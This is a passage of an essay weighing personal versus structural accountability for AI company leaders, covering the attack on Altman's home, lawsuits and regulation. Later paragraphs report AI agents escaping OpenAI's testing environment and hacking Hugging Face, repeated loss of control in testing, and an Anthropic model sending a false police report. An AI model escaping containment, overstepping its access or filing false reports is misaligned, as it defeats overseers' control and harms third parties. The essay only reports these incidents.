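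Several commentators blamed the attack on people who warn that AI could kill everyone. Wright (2026) collected their explanations and added his own in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against alarm about AI, read posts by the accused and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the dark outlook of "the Doomers" and said that spreading such ideas has consequences. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the warning in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

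Wright thinks people aren't morally responsible for violence their words provoke if they neither wanted nor encouraged it. But he thinks it is legitimate to ask which words and actions make violence more likely. In his view, rich people who block regulation may have contributed as much as Yudkowsky did, by persuading worried people that ordinary politics won't help them. He cites Brockman's $50 million donation to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Wright presents this argument as speculation and offers no evidence that the suspect knew about the donation.

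All four explanations fit the interests or earlier views of the people who gave them. Lehane works for Altman, Krishnan works for an administration that opposes slowing AI down, and Weiss-Blatt and Wright had already argued for their positions. Weiss-Blatt's explanation has the most support, because the posts and the text that police found both suggest that fear of extinction was part of the suspect's motive. But that doesn't make violence a logical outcome of the fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

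The evidence for Altman's suggestion is much weaker. The suspect had joined PauseAI's forum long before the New Yorker article appeared, and the court documents, as Lozano and Oyekanmi describe them, concern extinction, not Altman's honesty. Earlier that month, someone had also shot at the home of a city councilman who supported a data center, so opponents of AI can turn violent without a magazine profile of their target. Framing experiments can't test Altman's suggestion because they measure ordinary readers' opinions, not rare crimes.

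Media coverage may still have influenced the choice of target. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Altman is "kind of the face of AI", and a man with a list of executives might well start with the most famous. But any such influence would have come from years of publicity, much of it friendly and some of it sought by Altman.

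## Should accountability target the leaders or the conditions they work under?

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but suing or replacing those leaders would achieve little if their successors did the same things. Holding someone accountable means making them explain what they did and face consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. Journalists, courts, boards and legislators can each do part of this. They can target Altman, Amodei and Musk personally, the companies, or the competitive and financial pressures every company faces.

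### The case against focusing on persons

Jacobin and the blogger Manton Reece both criticized the New Yorker's investigation of Altman, though they have little else in common. Jacobin argued that the story that matters "isn't his rise or fall", because the industry will go on overriding the public interest whoever leads it. If so, a successful campaign against Altman could do harm, because people might think his departure had solved the problem while his successor kept the same investors and contracts.

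In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, Reece, who had publicly defended Altman a year earlier, calls the investigation "an article about personality quirks and office drama". He thinks the reporters should have looked at where AI stands now and what it will do to the economy and society. He had decided not to publish this criticism but changed his mind after the attacks on Altman's home, because he thinks the language people use about AI has become too extreme.

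Jacobin's claim is too strong. Companies with similar costs and rivals have behaved differently over safety reports, political donations and military contracts, so the person in charge makes some difference. Reece has a point about proportion, but the article covers Altman's pursuit of Middle Eastern money as well as his personality. Marantz told WNYC Studios that one data center OpenAI is building in the United Arab Emirates will cover seven times the area of Central Park and draw roughly as much power as the city of Miami. Whether a company should put so much computing power in an autocracy is one of the larger questions Reece wanted reporters to ask.

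### The case for it

Investors and rivals can pressure a company not to wait, but someone still has to approve a release, knowing which tests are unfinished. Besides approving the release or delaying it, a chief executive under pressure can usually launch a weaker model, limit who may use the new one, or tell the board that the tests aren't done.

Leaders of AI companies also help create the conditions they work under. Altman pressed Biden administration officials to regulate AI more heavily. Within days of Donald Trump's return to office, he was promoting enormous data center projects with the new administration's support. In April 2026 he endorsed legislation to shield AI companies from some kinds of liability, according to The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Anthropic has spent money on politics to promote regulation. Many people will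 prefer Anthropic's cause, but both companies are trying to influence the rules for their own industry. Leaders who do this can't treat weak regulation as merely a condition imposed on them.

Concealment is harder to blame on competition than haste is, because a rival's launch doesn't force anyone to mislead the directors. Farrow found that WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman after his return, reported its findings only orally. OpenAI gave the public only a statement of about 800 words, whereas the firm's investigations of the Enron and WorldCom frauds produced hundreds of published pages. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board later had received the oral briefing. Someone with direct knowledge called this a lie, though Farrow allows that Altman may have been misinformed.

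Farrow also describes a director who apparently wanted to vote against turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. A lawyer warned that doing so could attract too much scrutiny, and the vote was recorded as an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account. Neither episode proves that Altman personally hid anything, since other directors and lawyers took part in both. But if Farrow is right, particular people decided what outsiders could find out. The prospect of a large share sale might explain their decision without justifying it.

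### How Farrow and Marantz defend their approach

Farrow says he takes on such stories because of "bigger structural issues" that affect people beyond the company. He thinks many of the industry's leaders have joined a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that reporters should find out as much as they can about all of these leaders as long as governments supervise them so little.

Marantz argues that someone who seeks power on the strength of his character can't reasonably object when reporters check it, and that this applies especially to Altman. Altman wrote blog posts and took people to dinner to persuade them that he was the person to trust with a technology that might kill everyone. Researchers turned down higher pay elsewhere partly because they believed that OpenAI was the responsible choice.

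Farrow's explanation of the 2023 board crisis is largely structural. "The main thing that happened here is that capitalism prevailed," he says in Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*. But he told The Verge that some of the investors who fought for Altman's return knew very little about the complaints against him, and now say they should have been more worried. If they mean it, better information about one man might have changed how they used their money.

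In hindsight, investors could have waited to hear more before they took Altman's side, since the board had publicly accused him of a lack of candor. Farrow also says that even people who knew the complaints firsthand fell silent or changed sides once they saw that Altman was winning.

### "Someone else will"

On his podcast in July 2025, the comedian Theo Von asked Altman whether AI development should slow down. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) paraphrases Altman as replying that if OpenAI doesn't move quickly, someone else will, and control of AI could pass to people who care less about its effects on society.

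Altman's argument starts from the prediction that AI would arrive about as fast without OpenAI. He is probably right that Google and others would have kept going. But their speed depends partly on OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT made them hurry. In Gan's model of three racing labs, the other two also slow down somewhat when one does. Every company can make the same prediction about its rivals, so the "someone else" in the argument is partly other executives making the same argument. If they all believe the prediction, they have a good reason to support a limit that binds everyone.

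Altman also assumes that OpenAI would handle AI better than whoever replaced it. Without this assumption, his argument gives no reason to prefer that OpenAI win. Although his defense is structural, this assumption is founder-centered, and it makes the character of OpenAI's leaders relevant. One investor told Farrow that Altman's record on honesty might put him at the bottom of the list of people who should build AGI, below several other leading figures. Several other people named Musk as the person who most definitely shouldn't build it. These are opinions, some from people with money at stake, but they address the comparison that Altman's defense depends on.

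If Altman is right on both points, that settles what OpenAI's restraint could have achieved, but not whether its leaders deserve blame for what they did. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can have a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could rightly refuse. Others think he should accept and slow the work down. Under either view, George cannot use the other chemist as an excuse if he takes the job and works as hard on the weapons as that chemist would have.

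By the same reasoning, Altman's defense works only if OpenAI has been more careful than its likely replacements, and its record doesn't clearly show that. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT and released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report. Its 2025 safety grade from the Future of Life Institute was below Anthropic's, above Google DeepMind's, and well above xAI's and Meta's. So the defense is stronger if the alternative was Musk than if it was Amodei or Hassabis.

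Pressure can reduce a person's blame if they would lose a great deal by resisting it. Mophat Okinyi, the Kenyan data worker, had far fewer alternatives than the executives whose product he helped make. A chief executive who slows down risks losing customers, influence and perhaps the company. The risk to the company deserves some weight, especially at Anthropic, which owes hundreds of billions of dollars under its compute contracts. But Anthropic's leaders chose to sign those contracts, knowing they would make it harder to slow down later.

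### Liability and shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young shows how individuals can be held responsible without claiming that they caused everything. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she distinguishes liability from the responsibility that people share for unjust social structures. A person is liable if they caused a harm voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Liability mainly concerns past actions and justifies blame, punishment or compensation.

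Young's main example of a structural injustice is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. She can't find another she can afford near her work, so she spends her savings on a car, then lacks the deposit for a new home and faces homelessness. Nobody she deals with breaks the law or treats her badly. Young argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce such outcomes shares a responsibility to change the system. This responsibility mainly concerns future action and doesn't imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together.

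Iris Marion Young argues that how much a person should do to change a system depends on how much power they have over it, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how easily they can act with others. In the AI industry, Altman, Amodei, large investors, and legislators have a lot of power. Employees with shares benefit from the system and can also act together. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to quit, and they could have used the same threat to demand slower releases.

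Under Young's distinction, a critic can hold Altman liable for misleading directors, if he did so, and also say that he shares responsibility for the AI race with thousands of other people. But the race differs from Sandy's housing market, where thousands of landlords and buyers each have a tiny effect. A handful of executives make the most important decisions about frontier AI, and they have warned publicly about the dangers. Liability therefore covers more of what goes wrong in AI than it does in housing.

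Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that people who keep neglecting a forward-looking responsibility eventually deserve blame for the neglect. By that reasoning, any leader who called for a slowdown in September 2026 and later lobbied against binding limits would deserve blame for the lobbying, even if joining the race was not wrong.

### What each remedy could change

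Critics have tried or proposed four kinds of remedy, which act on different causes:

| Remedy | What it could change | What it would probably leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a chief executive | Honesty with the board, and decisions about tests, releases and customers | Debts, investors and rivals |
| Suing a company or its leader | Practices that a court forbids, and the profit from them | The practices of companies that plaintiffs didn't sue |
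| Legal duties for all large developers | What each company must test, publish and report | The speed of the race, unless the law limits it |
| Changing competition or access to compute | How fast companies can go, and what they gain by hurrying | Dishonesty inside a company |

Musk sought several of these remedies together in his case against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He wanted Altman off OpenAI's board. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he also wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

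On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the claims were dismissed over the time limit, the court never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, and neither side can cite the result as proof that the two men were honest or dishonest.

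Musk was also a poor representative of the public. He runs a competing AI company, which would have gained if a court had broken up OpenAI's business or removed its leader. OpenAI argued that he sued because he couldn't control it. The case still did more for accountability than most failed lawsuits, because it made OpenAI's leaders and former directors testify under oath.

California has sued OpenAI rather than its chief executive. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities as defendants, plus 100 placeholders for defendants the state may identify later, but no executives.

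Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was experimenting with, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. This explanation lies between the founder-centered and structural ones. Leaders do a lot to shape a company's culture, but competition may reward that culture, and it can outlast them.

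Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This resembles Altman's argument that someone else will build AI anyway, and it has a similar weakness, since other labs' problems don't show that OpenAI monitored its own agents properly. But those problems limit what the lawsuit can achieve, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Google or Anthropic.

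Lecher (2026) reports in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. If he wins that, every developer, regardless of who runs it, would have less to gain from cutting corners.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, which avoided the problem of singling out one company. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite incidents involving more than one lab, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also use the leaders' warnings as evidence, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things will go "really,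 really badly" and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon".

Those warnings show that the leaders knew AI could be dangerous in general. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders knew about any particular product, especially when they are a decade old. Using them in court may also lead companies' lawyers to advise executives to keep quiet. A legal duty to disclose dangers would help, because silence would then carry a legal risk too.

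On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company and putting children at risk (Fortune, 2026). The state wants damages, a court order, surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive who may have to pay personally has a stronger reason to refuse a risky launch. The state will need evidence of what Altman himself knew and did.

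A private lawsuit against Altman shows how a focus on his character can distract from that evidence. Michael Lines, a Californian who says that OpenAI's ambition nearly killed him, seeks damages and better safeguards for other users. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites Mira Murati's accusation that Altman created chaos, and asserts that the board dismissed him over safety concerns. The directors gave a different reason in court, and WilmerHale also found a different reason. Murati's accusation concerns how Altman treated executives, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT was unsafe for Lines.

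Existing rules mostly put duties on companies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The safety audits in the White House accord are voluntary commitments by companies. None of the three makes a named chief executive accountable for these duties.

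Changes to competition or compute would have the widest effects, but structural writers disagree about which changes to make. Political economists who want to weaken the largest technology companies would welcome more independent laboratories. In most models of the race, more competitors mean more danger, so a merger would be safer, though it would give fewer people even more power. A common limit on speed or compute would avoid the choice between more laboratories and fewer. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that restricting compute can backfire when there are only a few competitors. A government would also need to know a lot about the companies to choose a sensible limit.

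### Where the two approaches need each other

Most of that knowledge concerns what particular people did. OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says the company refused to give details of all the incidents. Legislators can't easily write a rule to prevent another incident if they don't know whether the cause was poor equipment, a rushed schedule or a manager who ignored a warning.

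Several reforms that Farrow described to The Verge respond to specific failures he had found. After learning that WilmerHale reported its findings orally, he suggested requiring written public records of such investigations. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, had written to the board that the company was straying from its safety mission. Farrow thinks people like Leike need federal whistleblower protection and an outside body to go to. He says he isn't endorsing a specific policy. Both proposals came from reporting on one company's leaders, but a structural critic could adopt either.

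Distrust of one leader is a poor basis for a rule, because a review that applied only to leaders with bad reputations would miss mistakes by well-liked ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, argues for outside review of Altman's decisions. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether readers would want Altman deciding alone to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. In *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem*, Kafka asks more generally, "should we trust anyone with that power?" The question applies to Amodei, Musk and Hassabis too, because an honest person can also misjudge a danger.

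People who want to remove a leader need institutions that can do it. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but not enough support from staff and investors to make the decision last. Anthropic's founders hold special shares that make them even harder to remove. A board that wanted to replace a founder would need its own sources of information, a successor whom employees would accept, and investors who had agreed in advance to respect its decision. OpenAI's planned share sale could help because, as Farrow points out, shareholders could use Delaware law to demand documents about the WilmerHale investigation, although many of them would also press for growth.

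Corporate law already has a rule that combines personal and structural accountability. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports personally. Those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. The duty comes with the job, so it applies to both a founder and his replacement. If legislators required the same certification for AI safety reports, a chief executive could no longer blame competition for a false one, though companies that reported honestly could still race to develop AI before their competitors.
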